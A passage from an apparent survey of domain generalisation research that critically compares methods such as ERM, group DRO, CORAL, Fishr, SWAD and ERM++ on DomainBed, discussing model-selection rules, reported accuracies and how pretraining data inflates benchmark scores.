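Spectral decoupling is a penalty that does not use domain labels. Changing the starting point changed each method's accuracy by 15 to 20 points, while the three methods differed by less than four points when they all started from ERM or all started from Bonsai. IRM did slightly worse from Bonsai than from ERM, although a second variant of the Bonsai start raised its accuracy to 69.9%.

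Zhang and colleagues left group DRO out of their experiments, reasoning that it performs like V-REx. This seems inconsistent with the results of Krueger and colleagues, in which V-REx did far better than group DRO.

They also reversed the difficulty of the task by making shape a better predictor than colour in the training data. Methods that look for the second-easiest feature, among which they include Just Train Twice, then failed. These methods assume that a network learns the spurious feature first, which is true of Colored MNIST because its designers built it that way.

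## The DomainBed comparison

By 2020, researchers had published scores for more than thirty domain generalisation algorithms. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz collected these scores and found no fair way to compare them, because researchers had used different datasets, networks and ways of choosing settings. Some did not explain how they chose the settings, so they may have used the test data.

The ERM baseline was also weak. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained ERM carefully, it reached 85.7% on PACS, 77.4% on VLCS and 67.5% on OfficeHome, while the best earlier methods had reached 84.5%, 75.9% and 65.5%. They suspect that the improvement came from a larger network, careful tuning and random changes to the training images, such as cropping, mirroring and altered colours. They also turned one image in ten grey, which may help a model trained on photographs to recognise sketches. The earlier methods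 might improve just as much with the same network, tuning and image changes, so these scores do not show that those methods are ineffective. But a new method's lead over an old ERM score may come from the network or the tuning rather than the method.

### Seven datasets and one protocol

DomainBed puts all methods through the same procedure on seven datasets.

| Dataset | Domains | Images | Classes |
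|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | Three levels of agreement between colour and label | 70,000 | 2 |
| Rotated MNIST | Digits turned by 0, 15, 30, 45, 60 or 75 degrees | 70,000 | 10 |
| VLCS | Four collections of photographs | 10,729 | 5 |
| PACS | Art paintings, cartoons, photographs, sketches | 9,991 | 7 |
| OfficeHome | Art, clip art, product pictures, photographs | 15,588 | 65 |
| TerraIncognita | Four camera-trap locations | 24,788 | 10 |
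| DomainNet | Clip art, infographics, paintings, quick drawings, photographs, sketches | 586,575 | 345 |

Runs on the two digit datasets train a small network, while runs on the other five fine-tune a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Nearly all the methods score about 98% on Rotated MNIST, so it is of little use for comparing them.

For each method and each hidden domain, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained 20 models with randomly drawn settings, such as the learning rate, the batch size and the strength of any penalty. They then repeated the whole procedure twice with new settings, new starting weights and new divisions of the data. Each published score is the mean of the three runs, with its standard error. Repeating the search matters because one method can beat another just by drawing better settings. The first round of experiments required training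 45,900 networks.

Every method gets the same 20 draws, however many settings it has. Fishr adds three settings to the four that ERM has on the real datasets, so its 20 draws cover a larger space more thinly. Whoever proposes a method also chooses the ranges for its settings, and DomainBed has no rule for how to set them.

### Three rules for choosing a model

Someone still has to pick one of the 20 models. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method without a rule for this choice is incomplete, and they compare three rules:

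- In training-domain validation, the researcher sets aside 20% of each training domain and picks the model with the highest accuracy on these images together. This assumes that test images resemble training images.
- In leave-one-domain-out cross-validation, the researcher trains extra models, each without one of the training domains, and measures each model on the domain it missed. The settings with the best mean accuracy then serve to train a final model on all the training domains. This assumes that the training and test domains come from one common distribution over domains.
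- In test-domain validation, the researcher picks the model with the highest accuracy on a held-out part of the hidden domain. DomainBed allows one measurement per model and only at the end of training. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider this a valid way to compare methods, but use it to see how much better choices could help.

Suppose that 20 models have an average accuracy of 47% on the hidden domain, with a standard deviation of three points, and that accuracy on the training domains does not predict which models do best on it. Training-domain validation then gives 47% on average. The best of 20 normally distributed values lies about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so test-domain validation gives about 52.6% with the same training method.

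On TerraIncognita, ERM scored 47.2% with training-domain validation and 52.7% with test-domain validation. In a later set of runs, test-domain validation raised ERM's accuracy by 9.6 percentage points at one camera location and by 3.2 at another. It made almost no difference on VLCS and OfficeHome.

Comparing scores obtained under different validation rules can make the weaker method look stronger. On TerraIncognita, AND-mask scores 49.8% with test-domain validation, 3.7 points above ERM's 46.1% with training-domain validation. When both methods use the same rule, AND-mask trails ERM by 1.5 points with training-domain validation and by 3.2 points with test-domain validation.

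Ramé and colleagues nevertheless defend test-domain validation. They point out that training-domain validation favours weak penalties, because features specific to the training domains also help on held-out images from those domains. They add that a sensible user would label a few new images before relying on a classifier. This is probably true, but the user could also train on those images, which would no longer be domain generalisation.

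Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation did worse than training-domain validation, although it seems closest to the real task. ERM's mean accuracy over all seven datasets was 63.8% with leave-one-domain-out cross-validation and 67.0% with training-domain validation. Colored MNIST accounts for about four fifths of this difference, and the gap over the five real datasets is 0.9 points. The remaining gap may arise because leave-one-domain-out cross-validation selects hyperparameters using models trained on one fewer domain than the final model.

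### Accuracy with training-domain validation

The table gives accuracies in per cent for ResNet-50, with standard errors. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz published the 2020 figures. The other rows, except the one for GGA, appear in a comparison by Ramé and colleagues, who ran Fishr and IGA themselves. The last column is the simple mean of the accuracies on the five datasets.

| Method | Who ran it | VLCS | PACS | OfficeHome | TerraIncognita | DomainNet | Mean |
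|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | DomainBed, 2020 | 77.4 ± 0.3 | 85.7 ± 0.5 | 67.5 ± 0.5 | 47.2 ± 0.4 | 41.2 ± 0.2 | 63.8 |
| ERM | DomainBed, 2021 | 77.5 ± 0.4 | 85.5 ± 0.2 | 66.5 ± 0.3 | 46.1 ± 1.8 | 40.9 ± 0.1 | 63.3 |
| Group DRO | DomainBed, 2020 | 77.2 ± 0.6 | 84.1 ± 0.4 | 66.9 ± 0.3 | 47.0 ± 0.3 | 33.7 ± 0.2 | 61.8 |
| Group DRO | DomainBed, 2021 | 76.7 ± 0.6 | 84.4 ± 0.8 | 66.0 ± 0.7 | 43.2 ± 1.1 | 33.3 ± 0.2 | 60.7 |
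| CORAL | DomainBed, 2020 | 77.7 ± 0.5 | 86.0 ± 0.2 | 68.6 ± 0.4 | 46.4 ± 0.8 | 41.8 ± 0.2 | 64.1 |
| CORAL | DomainBed, 2021 | 78.8 ± 0.6 | 86.2 ± 0.3 | 68.7 ± 0.3 | 47.6 ± 1.0 | 41.5 ± 0.1 | 64.6 |
| V-REx | DomainBed, 2021 | 78.3 ± 0.2 | 84.9 ± 0.6 | 66.4 ± 0.6 | 46.4 ± 0.6 | 33.6 ± 2.9 | 61.9 |
| AND-mask | Shahtalebi and colleagues, 2021 | 78.1 ± 0.9 | 84.4 ± 0.9 | 65.6 ± 0.4 | 44.6 ± 0.3 | 37.2 ± 0.6 | 62.0 |
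| SAND-mask | Shahtalebi and colleagues, 2021 | 77.4 ± 0.2 | 84.6 ± 0.9 | 65.8 ± 0.4 | 42.9 ± 1.7 | 32.1 ± 0.6 | 60.6 |
| IGA, all layers | Ramé and colleagues, 2022 | – | – | 57.1 | – | – | – |
| IGA, classifier only | Ramé and colleagues, 2022 | – | – | 66.8 | – | – | – |
| Fish | Shi and colleagues, 2021 | 77.8 ± 0.3 | 85.5 ± 0.3 | 68.6 ± 0.4 | 45.1 ± 1.3 | 42.7 ± 0.2 | 63.9 |
| Fishr | Ramé and colleagues, 2022 | 77.8 ± 0.1 | 85.5 ± 0.4 | 67.8 ± 0.1 | 47.4 ± 1.6 | 41.7 ± 0.0 | 64.0 |
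| GGA | Ballas and Diou, 2025 | 79.9 ± 0.4 | 87.3 ± 0.4 | 68.5 ± 0.2 | 50.6 ± 0.1 | 45.2 ± 0.2 | 66.3 |

CORAL, which matches features and not gradients, has the highest mean among the methods from before 2025.

GGA's row is not directly comparable with the others, because its training and its search for settings were different.

### Differences between methods and between runs

With three repetitions per method, a difference between two methods has to be about 2.8 times its standard error to be significant at the usual 5% level. On VLCS, PACS and TerraIncognita, no method from before 2025 beats the 2021 ERM runs by that much. On TerraIncognita, ERM's standard error is 1.8 points, which is larger than any of these methods' lead over ERM.

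On OfficeHome, CORAL led ERM by 2.2 points in the 2021 runs, about five times the standard error of the lead. In the 2020 runs it led by 1.1 points, less than twice the standard error. CORAL's score barely changed between the two years, but ERM's fell by a point.

Group DRO's accuracy on TerraIncognita changed even more, from 47.0 ± 0.3% in the first set of runs to 43.2 ± 1.1% in the second. If the standard errors covered all the variation, a difference this large would be unlikely. Something else in the experiments may have changed between the two sets, so the difference can't be attributed to chance alone. Still, two careful evaluations of the same method, on the same dataset and backbone, can differ by more than most of the gains in the table.

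On DomainNet, unlike the other datasets, several methods differ clearly from ERM. Group DRO, V-REx and SAND-mask score seven to nine points below ERM, and AND-mask scores almost four points below. DomainNet leaves five domains for training, so a parameter's gradients are less likely to agree in sign than with three. That could explain part of AND-mask's gap to ERM, but not why SAND-mask, which is meant to avoid dead zones, scores five points lower than AND-mask.

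Fish's accuracy on DomainNet is 1.8 points higher than ERM's, about eight times the standard error of the difference. Some of this lead may come from more training, because Fish takes a separate step for each training domain, so 5,000 updates with five domains contain 25,000 steps. Ballas and Diou trained for 15,000 steps on DomainNet and report 43.8% accuracy for ERM, higher than the 42.7% for Fish.

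Shi and colleagues also ran their control with randomly grouped images on three of the other datasets.

| Training | VLCS | PACS | OfficeHome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fish | 77.6 ± 0.5% | 85.5 ± 0.3% | 68.6 ± 0.9% |
| Fish with random groups | 77.7 ± 0.3% | 83.9 ± 0.7% | 66.5 ± 1.0% |
| ERM | 77.5 ± 0.4% | 85.5 ± 0.2% | 66.5 ± 0.3% |

"Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization" concludes that Fish does worse with random grouping than with domain labels on every dataset tested, but on VLCS random grouping is 0.1 points better. On PACS, domain labels only bring Fish back to the level of ERM. OfficeHome is the only one of the three datasets where Fish with domain labels beats both ERM and random grouping, and its lead over random grouping is about one and a half standard errors.

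Under this selection rule too, IGA does badly on OfficeHome when it compares gradients across the whole network. With the penalty restricted to the classifier, it beats ERM by only 0.3 points.

### Does Fishr beat ERM on every real dataset?

Using test-domain validation, Ramé and colleagues claim that Fishr is the only method to outperform ERM on all five real datasets. The table gives Fishr's lead over ERM in percentage points, using both sets of ERM runs.

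| Selection rule | ERM runs | VLCS | PACS | OfficeHome | TerraIncognita | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test domain | 2021 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Test domain | 2020 | 0.4 | −0.2 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Training domains | 2021 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| Training domains | 2020 | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The claim holds for the first row, which uses the same baseline as Ramé and colleagues. Even there, the leads on VLCS, PACS and TerraIncognita are less than twice their standard errors. With training-domain validation, Fishr ties with ERM on PACS, as Ramé and colleagues acknowledge. Against the 2020 runs, it is slightly behind on PACS under both rules. Ramé and colleagues give no results for the third rule, leave-one-domain-out cross-validation, so the claim remains untested there.

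The comparison also depends on the range of penalty strengths in the random search. Ramé and colleagues drew $\lambda$ from between 10 and 10,000 for their main results and published a second set with an upper limit of 100,000. With test-domain validation, Fishr's accuracy on TerraIncognita falls from 53.6% to 52.2% under the wider range, below ERM's 53.0%, but its accuracy rises on VLCS, PACS and DomainNet. They describe the two sets of results as mostly similar, which is fair for the averages but not for every dataset.

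About three quarters of Fishr's average lead over ERM comes from Colored MNIST. Fishr averages 70.8% over all seven datasets, compared with 68.7% for ERM. Without Colored MNIST, the averages are 71.1% for Fishr, 71.0% for CORAL and 70.5% for ERM. Fishr keeps a modest advantage on OfficeHome and DomainNet.

### Methods for new kinds of image and for changed correlations

Fishr's average combines results for two kinds of distribution shift that Ye and colleagues separate in *OoD-Bench*. They compared methods on one group of datasets dominated by diversity shift (new kinds of image) and another dominated by correlation shift (changed relations between image features and the label). Methods that were strong on one kind of shift had limitations on the other. Ramé and colleagues cite *OoD-Bench*, along with Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, for the finding that earlier methods did not significantly outperform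 ERM under controlled model selection.

The DomainBed results have the same pattern. Colored MNIST shows correlation shift, while the five real datasets mostly show diversity shift. The table gives each method's difference from ERM in percentage points under test-domain validation, calculated from the scores that Ramé and colleagues collected.

| Method | Colored MNIST | Mean of the five real datasets |
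|---|---|---|
| V-REx | +9.2 | −2.5 |
| SAND-mask | +4.5 | −2.9 |
| Fish | +4.0 | −0.2 |
| Group DRO | +3.3 | −1.7 |
| AND-mask | +0.8 | −1.7 |
| CORAL | +0.8 | +0.6 |
| Fishr | +11.0 | +0.7 |

V-REx compares losses between domains, while CORAL compares features without their labels. In Colored MNIST, the losses differ between domains, but the unlabelled features differ little. Features do differ between photographs and drawings, so CORAL has a difference to reduce there.

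Fishr is the only method in the table with a clear gain on Colored MNIST and no loss on the real datasets. Ramé and colleagues present this as its main strength, but the first column covers a single synthetic dataset and the second shows gains of less than a point. Most of V-REx's loss also comes from DomainNet. On the other four real datasets, its mean is only 0.3 points below ERM's.

The gains on Colored MNIST also disappear when the settings are chosen without test images, so a user who has none can get little of the advantage of V-REx or Fishr under correlation shift.

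### Why whole domains give group DRO little to work with

In DomainBed, group DRO treats each training domain as a group. On Waterbirds, most of group DRO's gain came from giving rare groups more weight. DomainBed's ERM already draws a batch of equal size from every domain, so group DRO has no rare domains to upweight. Using whole domains as groups also obscures the smaller groups where a model fails, because its errors on one class with a misleading background are averaged with its correct predictions for the other classes.

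The amount of training matters too. With the default settings, a PACS model trains on 96 images per step, or 480,000 over 5,000 steps. Its training set has about 6,000 images, so each image is used about 80 times. A ResNet-50 can fit so few images almost perfectly, and once every domain's loss is near zero, the group weights make little difference. This is consistent with the PACS scores, where group DRO is one or two points below ERM.

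On DomainNet, the same number of steps covers the training set only about twice. The losses stay high and differ between domains, so group DRO can weight the domains very differently, but its accuracy drops by more than seven points.

The results for each hidden domain suggest why. With training-domain validation, group DRO is 10.9 points less accurate than ERM when clip art is hidden, 12.9 for paintings, 8.0 for photographs and 9.7 for sketches, but only 1.3 for infographics. Infographics mix pictures with text and diagrams, and ERM classifies only 18.8% of them correctly. If they also have the highest loss during training, group DRO will put most of its weight on them whenever they are in the training set, at the expense of the other domains. The small gap when they are absent fits this explanation, but only the group weights could confirm it. The result for quick drawings is harder to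 interpret, because the gap is also small, at 2.9 points, but amounts to about a quarter of ERM's 12.2% accuracy on them.

### Results from 2025

All the scores in the main table except GGA's date from 2020 to 2022. When Ballas and Diou compared GGA with earlier methods in 2025, they copied these published scores for group DRO, V-REx, CORAL, Fish and AND-mask.

GGA's mean of 66.3% is three points above that of the 2021 ERM runs, and it leads on every dataset. No earlier gradient method comes close to this. But the conditions differ in several ways:

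- The ERM figures for PACS, OfficeHome and TerraIncognita match the 2021 ones down to the standard errors, so they are almost certainly copied as well.
- Ballas and Diou took their search ranges from another method, partly to save computation.
- Training on DomainNet lasted 15,000 steps instead of 5,000. GGA's lead there is 4.3 points over the 2021 ERM runs but only 1.4 over the ERM figure of 43.8% in the 2025 comparison.
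- The search periods vary between datasets, and the sensitivity test that supports an early search used PACS, which is also one of the benchmark datasets.

Rerunning ERM with the same code and search would show how much of the lead is due to GGA. In the meantime, SAGM, which seeks flat minima and does not compare domains, is a stronger baseline. Its published mean is 66.1%, 0.2 points below GGA's. SAGM is ahead by 1.6 points on OfficeHome, GGA is ahead by 1.8 on TerraIncognita, and they are almost level on VLCS and DomainNet.

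Ballas and Diou retrained the older methods only with GGA's search added to each. The table gives mean accuracy over VLCS, PACS, OfficeHome and TerraIncognita.

| Method | Published result | 2025 run with GGA's search |
|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 67.6% | 69.0% |
| AND-mask | 68.2% | 68.5% |
| ERM | 68.9% | 71.6% |
| V-REx | 69.0% | 70.0% |
| Fish | 69.3% | 70.3% |
| CORAL | 70.3% | 70.5% |
| SAGM | 71.4% | 71.2% |

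The GGA paper compares scores from left to right across the table as evidence that GGA improves most methods. Each gain is the difference between a new run and a copied score, so it may partly reflect differences in code or settings. Comparing the runs in the last column avoids the copied scores, although the settings may still differ between methods. All these runs include the search, and the one that continues with ordinary training has the highest accuracy. Adding group DRO's weights lowers accuracy by 2.6 points, and adding AND-mask lowers it by 3.1.

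## Pretrained backbones, weight averaging and what the scores measure

The ResNet-50 runs in the DomainBed comparison start from similar ImageNet weights, and each keeps the parameters from a single training step. Changing the starting weights or averaging parameters across steps can raise mean accuracy by more than any alignment method from before 2025 did.

### Averaging the weights along training

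Weight averaging takes the mean of each parameter over many training steps and uses the resulting network for predictions. Ordinary training instead uses the parameters from a single step, which depend partly on the last few batches.

Suppose a model has one parameter, the training loss is zero when that parameter is between 0 and 10, and the loss in a new domain is zero when it is between 2 and 12. If training stops at 0.5, the model fits the training data but not the new domain. If the parameter moves back and forth across the 0 to 10 range during training, the average of its values is near 5, where both losses are zero.

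*SWAD* (Cha, Chun and colleagues, 2021) applied this idea to domain generalisation. An older method, stochastic weight averaging, usually averages fewer than ten snapshots from a fixed part of training. SWAD averages the weights from every step within a window set by the loss on held-out images from the training domains. The window opens when this loss stops falling and closes once it stays above 1.3 times its opening level (1.2 times on VLCS).

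The choice of window matters more than the number of snapshots. In tests on PACS and VLCS, the older method had a mean accuracy of 81.6%. Including every step of the same fixed window gave 81.7%, while choosing the window by validation loss but keeping only every hundredth step gave 82.2%. Choosing the window by validation loss and including every step gave 83.0%.

SWAD keeps the ERM objective and uses domain labels only to put equal numbers of images from each domain in every batch. Its mean accuracy over the five real DomainBed datasets was 66.9%, compared with 60.7% for group DRO, 61.9% for V-REx and 64.5% for CORAL. GGA reached a slightly lower 66.3% in 2025.

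Cha and colleagues report a gain of 3.6 points over ERM, but they compare against the published ERM score of 63.3%. They trained for 15,000 steps on DomainNet instead of 5,000, which alone raised ERM's accuracy there by 3.1 points. Their own ERM runs averaged 64.2%, so weight averaging added about 2.7 points.

They also prove an upper limit on a model's loss in a new domain. The limit is the sum of the highest training loss within a small distance of the model's parameters, half the average difference between the training and test distributions, and a term for sampling error. The loss lies between 0 and 1, and the difference is 2 when two distributions have no images in common, as with photographs and sketches. The second term is then 1, so the limit holds for any model and can't explain SWAD's accuracy, which makes the experiments better evidence for the method.

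Matching features across domains with CORAL still helped a little after weight averaging. CORAL with SWAD scored 67.3%, 0.4 points more than SWAD alone, whereas CORAL without averaging beat the published ERM score by 1.2 points. The combined version used default settings, so tuning might increase its lead. Gains from different methods do not always add up. SAM, which also seeks flat minima, beat ERM, but SAM with SWAD scored 65.5%, less than SWAD alone.

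### A stronger version of ordinary training

*ERM++* (Teterwak, Saito and colleagues, 2023) also kept the average loss as the objective and improved the rest of the training procedure. The table shows how a ResNet-50's mean accuracy on the same five datasets rose with each added change.

| Change to ERM | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| Starting point | 63.7% |
| Average the weights along training | 66.0% |
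| Retrain on the training and validation images together | 66.5% |
| Train the new final layer before the rest of the network | 67.3% |
| Set the length of training separately for each dataset | 67.6% |
| Start from AugMix weights | 68.9% |

The second pass over the data adds the validation images to the training set and keeps the training length they helped to choose. It uses no test images. Training the final layer first protects the pretrained features, because a randomly initialised layer produces large, noisy gradients that would otherwise change the whole network. The AugMix weights also come from training on ImageNet, but that training rewards consistent predictions across altered versions of an image.

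Weight averaging gives the largest single gain, 2.3 points. In a separate test, Teterwak and colleagues removed one component at a time and reported a mean of 65.9% without weight averaging, but the five scores in that row average 63.9%. The PACS score, 72.3%, is probably a misprint for 82.3%, which would make the printed mean correct.

ERM++ can train for up to four times as many steps as the usual DomainBed run, but it still reached 68.4% with fewer.

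The choice of starting weights can make a larger difference than the choice of objective. Two sets of ResNet-50 weights, both with about 80% accuracy on ImageNet, led to mean accuracies of 68.3% and 62.3% on the five datasets. The standard weights had 76.1% accuracy on ImageNet but led to a mean of 66.6%. Better accuracy on the pretraining task therefore does not guarantee better domain generalisation.

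Other methods also add less to the stronger baseline. MIRO, which keeps the network's features close to the pretrained ones, improved ordinary ERM from 64.2% to 65.9%, but ERM++ only from 68.9% to 69.4%. The main results for SWAD and ERM++ do not include the same test for group DRO or Fish, so these two methods might still benefit from better training.

### Scores with a CLIP backbone

CLIP is a pair of networks, one for images and one for text, trained to match about 400 million pictures from the web with their captions. Recent work on domain generalisation often fine-tunes CLIP's image network, a vision transformer called ViT-B/16, instead of a ResNet-50.

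SAGE combines a search for flat minima with noise that depends on gradient disagreement. Ballas and Diou report the following percentage accuracies with this backbone in their 2026 paper on SAGE.

| Method | VLCS | PACS | OfficeHome | TerraIncognita | DomainNet | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 81.9 | 95.9 | 84.1 | 56.1 | 59.5 | 75.5 |
| CORAL | 82.6 | 96.4 | 83.8 | 57.5 | 59.8 | 76.0 |
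| Fish | 82.7 | 96.9 | 85.0 | 58.0 | 59.1 | 76.3 |
| SAM | 82.9 | 96.6 | 85.4 | 56.2 | 59.8 | 76.2 |
| SAGM | 82.8 | 96.8 | 85.2 | 58.0 | 59.5 | 76.4 |
| GGA | 84.1 | 97.2 | 85.7 | 58.8 | 59.8 | 77.1 |
| BOA | 86.5 | 97.4 | 86.0 | 60.3 | 60.2 | 78.1 |
| SAGE | 85.5 | 97.4 | 87.1 | 61.1 | 63.4 | 78.9 |

The published mean for Fish is 75.0%, which would put it below ERM, but its five scores average 76.3%. BOA starts from a model trained with SAM and explores low-loss paths between different minima.

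Replacing the ResNet-50 with CLIP raises ERM's mean by about 12 points, from 63.3% to 75.5%. The alignment methods still beat ERM by small margins. CORAL leads by 0.5 points and Fish by 0.8, much as they do with a ResNet-50. GGA's lead falls from 3.0 points to 1.6, although neither figure comes from a fully matched comparison.

SAGE's lead of 3.4 points over ERM is larger, but Ballas and Diou copied the earlier methods' scores from another 2026 paper, and the table has no standard errors. DomainNet accounts for nearly all of SAGE's advantage over BOA. Without it, SAGE averages 82.8% and BOA 82.6%. DomainNet scores depend heavily on training length with a ResNet-50, so SAGE's result there especially needs a comparison with ERM under the same settings.

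ERM scores vary widely between papers. Teterwak and colleagues claim an improvement of more than 15% over an ERM score of 61.1% for a ViT-B backbone, but that score is 14 points below the one in the SAGE table. ERM++ reached 78.6% when it started from DINOv2, a network trained on 142 million images without text, and 76.9% when it started from CLIP. The CLIP result is only 1.4 points above the ERM score in the SAGE table.

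The SAGE table does not include group DRO, V-REx or Fishr. The closest evidence for group DRO comes from a different vision transformer, pretrained without labels. With that model, group DRO did about as well as ERM on four datasets and worse on DomainNet.

### How well CLIP does before fine-tuning

CLIP can classify images without any training on the benchmark, which is called zero-shot classification. It compares its representation of an image with its representations of short texts such as "a photo of a dog" and chooses the closest text. The table's zero-shot scores come from *ERM++*, and its fine-tuned scores come from the SAGE paper.

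| Dataset | Duplicates found in LAION-400M | CLIP, zero-shot | CLIP, fine-tuned with ERM | CLIP, fine-tuned with SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 9% | 96.1% | 95.9% | 97.4% |
| VLCS | 0% | 82.4% | 81.9% | 85.5% |
| OfficeHome | 8% | 82.3% | 84.1% | 87.1% |
| DomainNet | 7.5% | 57.7% | 59.5% | 63.4% |
| TerraIncognita | 0% | 23.1% | 56.1% | 61.1% |

On PACS and VLCS, fine-tuning with ERM on three of the domains did not improve accuracy on the fourth. On OfficeHome and DomainNet, fine-tuning added less than two points. High scores on these four datasets therefore come mostly from pretraining. The training domains contributed a large gain only on TerraIncognita, whose camera-trap pictures CLIP classifies badly before fine-tuning.

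The second column comes from a search of LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images used as a stand-in for CLIP's training data. Teterwak and colleagues took 200 images from each benchmark, retrieved the closest match for each and checked by eye whether the two were the same picture. Duplicates cannot fully explain CLIP's high scores, since it also does well on VLCS, where the sample had no duplicates.

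Pretraining helps less when the images are unlike those on the web. On satellite images, CLIP scored 19.7% without fine-tuning, while ERM++ scored 48.2% starting from CLIP, 48.1% from a ResNet-50 and 54.8% from DINOv2. For tumours in tissue slides, CLIP scored 55.3% without fine-tuning, while ERM++ scored 93.7% starting from CLIP, 89.4% from a ResNet-50 and 95.9% from DINOv2.

### Information from ImageNet labels

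The same concern applies to the older backbone, a ResNet-50 pretrained on labelled ImageNet photographs. Yu, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* that this network already has information about some of the hidden domains. They compared fine-tuning, which changes the whole network, with linear probing, which trains only the final layer and so relies entirely on pretrained features. They also measured how far each domain is from ImageNet, using a standard distance between the feature statistics of two sets of images.

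| Hidden domain | Distance from ImageNet | Linear probing | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OfficeHome, photographs | 57 | 79.7% | 75.7% |
| OfficeHome, art | 62 | 64.0% | 61.1% |
| OfficeHome, product pictures | 78 | 77.7% | 73.9% |
| OfficeHome, clip art | 92 | 50.3% | 51.1% |
| PACS, photographs | 104 | 97.7% | 97.4% |
| PACS, art paintings | 128 | 71.8% | 86.1% |
| PACS, cartoons | 149 | 53.8% | 80.4% |
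| PACS, sketches | 210 | 45.9% | 77.1% |

Linear probing does better on the domains closest to ImageNet and much worse on the most distant ones. Its mean on OfficeHome, 67.9%, is close to Fishr's 67.8% in the DomainBed comparison. A method could therefore raise its OfficeHome score just by preserving pretrained features, without finding anything the training domains have in common.

This can happen even when the test images are not in ImageNet, because fine-tuning on a small dataset can also damage features that would have worked well in the new domain, an explanation that Yu and colleagues discuss. Linear probing does not always do better on real photographs, however. TerraIncognita contains real photographs, and fine-tuning scored 48.1% there while linear probing scored 37.6%.

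They recommend starting from self-supervised weights, which come from training on images without labels. With these weights, linear probing no longer beat fine-tuning. On OfficeHome, using a ResNet-50 pretrained with MoCo-v2, linear probing scored 43.4% and fine-tuning scored 57.3%. This may be because less information about the test classes leaks through the pretrained weights, or because the features are less suitable for a linear classifier, but the comparison doesn't show which.

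When a dataset has six domains, their new comparison also tests each model on two hidden domains at once. Settings that happen to suit several hidden domains are harder to find than settings that suit one. In one experiment on NICO++, which contains photographs of 60 kinds of object in different surroundings, using test data to choose settings raised accuracy by 1.26 points with one hidden domain and by 0.72 with three.

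The table gives mean accuracies over PACS, VLCS, OfficeHome, NICO++ and DomainNet. MoCo-v3 is the self-supervised version of the vision transformer.

| Method | ResNet-50, labelled ImageNet | ResNet-50, MoCo-v2 | ViT-B/16, MoCo-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 69.6% | 65.7% | 71.8% |
| Group DRO | 67.6% | 64.9% | 71.3% |
| Fishr | 70.2% | 65.4% | 71.8% |
| CORAL | 70.9% | 67.8% | 71.9% |
| SWAD | 72.9% | 69.0% | 73.8% |

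Among the ten methods tested, SWAD ranks first with every backbone, and also when the networks start from random weights. Fishr's small lead over ERM disappears with self-supervised weights. CORAL keeps a lead of about two points with MoCo-v2 but not with MoCo-v3.

Group DRO trails ERM mainly on DomainNet, where its accuracy is 3.0 points lower with MoCo-v2 and 2.5 points lower with MoCo-v3. Its mean accuracy over the other four datasets is within 0.4 points of ERM's with both backbones. These results still don't show a benefit from using whole domains as groups, but the loss is much smaller than the older DomainNet scores suggest.

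Yu and colleagues emphasise the changes in ranking, which are less informative than the accuracies. With MoCo-v3, the methods ranked second to seventh all score between 71.6% and 72.0%. The new comparison also changed the test domains, the length of some runs and the hyperparameter search, so these could also have contributed to the changes in ranking, along with the different starting weights.

They support their recommendation by correlating the ranking of ten methods under each set of pretrained weights with the ranking of the same methods trained from random weights. The rank correlation is 0.26 for weights pretrained on ImageNet with labels, 0.58 for MoCo-v2 and 0.60 for MoCo-v3. With so few methods, a correlation must be about 0.65 to be significant at the 5% level, so this evidence is suggestive at most.

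### Images that pretraining has already learned

A mean score does not show which test images a method classifies correctly because of what it learned from the training domains. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) looked for a measure, taken before fine-tuning, that would predict whether the fine-tuned model classifies an image correctly.

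They compared two measures on the five real DomainBed datasets. The first, the similarity between a test image and its nearest neighbour in LAION-400M, predicted accuracy only weakly. The second, which they call the alignment score, is the cosine similarity between CLIP's representations of the image and of its correct label as text. This score is unrelated to gradient alignment.

The alignment score predicted accuracy much better. After fine-tuning with VL2V-SD, a recent method for CLIP-like models, accuracy was close to perfect for images with high scores and could be almost zero for those with low scores. Pretraining therefore helps more when it already connects a test image with the right word than when its data includes a similar picture.

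Teterwak and colleagues then used the score to split each benchmark into images the pretrained model had learned well and images it had not. On the well-learned images, recent methods sometimes outperformed a model trained on the hidden domain. All the methods did poorly on the rest, where CLIPood, a newer method, was slightly worse than MIRO combined with weight averaging.

Some drop in accuracy is unavoidable when the second part consists of images on which the starting model does badly. A low score can also have causes that no training method could fix, such as wrong labels or, in VLCS, pictures that could be labelled dog, person or chair but have only one of these labels. The newer method's lack of progress on the difficult part is more informative than the drop. Its higher overall score therefore need not mean that it learns more from the training domains.

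### Drawings in the pretraining data

Sketches are an unfamiliar style for a network pretrained on ImageNet, but much less so for CLIP. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) examines how far CLIP's success on drawings and paintings depends on other drawings and paintings in its training data.

They labelled 19,000 web images by hand as natural images, renditions (such as sketches, paintings and graphics) or ambiguous cases. They judged mainly by texture, which is flat or simplified in renditions. They then trained classifiers on 13,000 of these images and applied them to LAION-200M, a version of LAION-400M without near-duplicates. With thresholds strict enough for 98% precision on validation images, at least 7.9% of the collection, about 16 million images, were renditions. The share in ImageNet was 0.4%.

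Removing near-copies of test images from the training data does not solve this problem. An earlier study removed them and found that CLIP still generalised well. But Mayilvahanan and colleagues show that at least 6.4% of the remaining images were renditions, so CLIP could still learn what sketches look like from them.

They therefore trained CLIP from scratch on 57 million natural images selected by the strict classifier. This model performed noticeably worse on renditions than expected from CLIP's results with its usual training, and they conclude that training on examples of the test styles explains a significant part of CLIP's apparent robustness. The model still generalised somewhat from photographs to renditions. Because the classifier's precision is 98%, about a million of the selected images may still be ambiguous or renditions, in which case the true effect of removing renditions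 would be somewhat larger.

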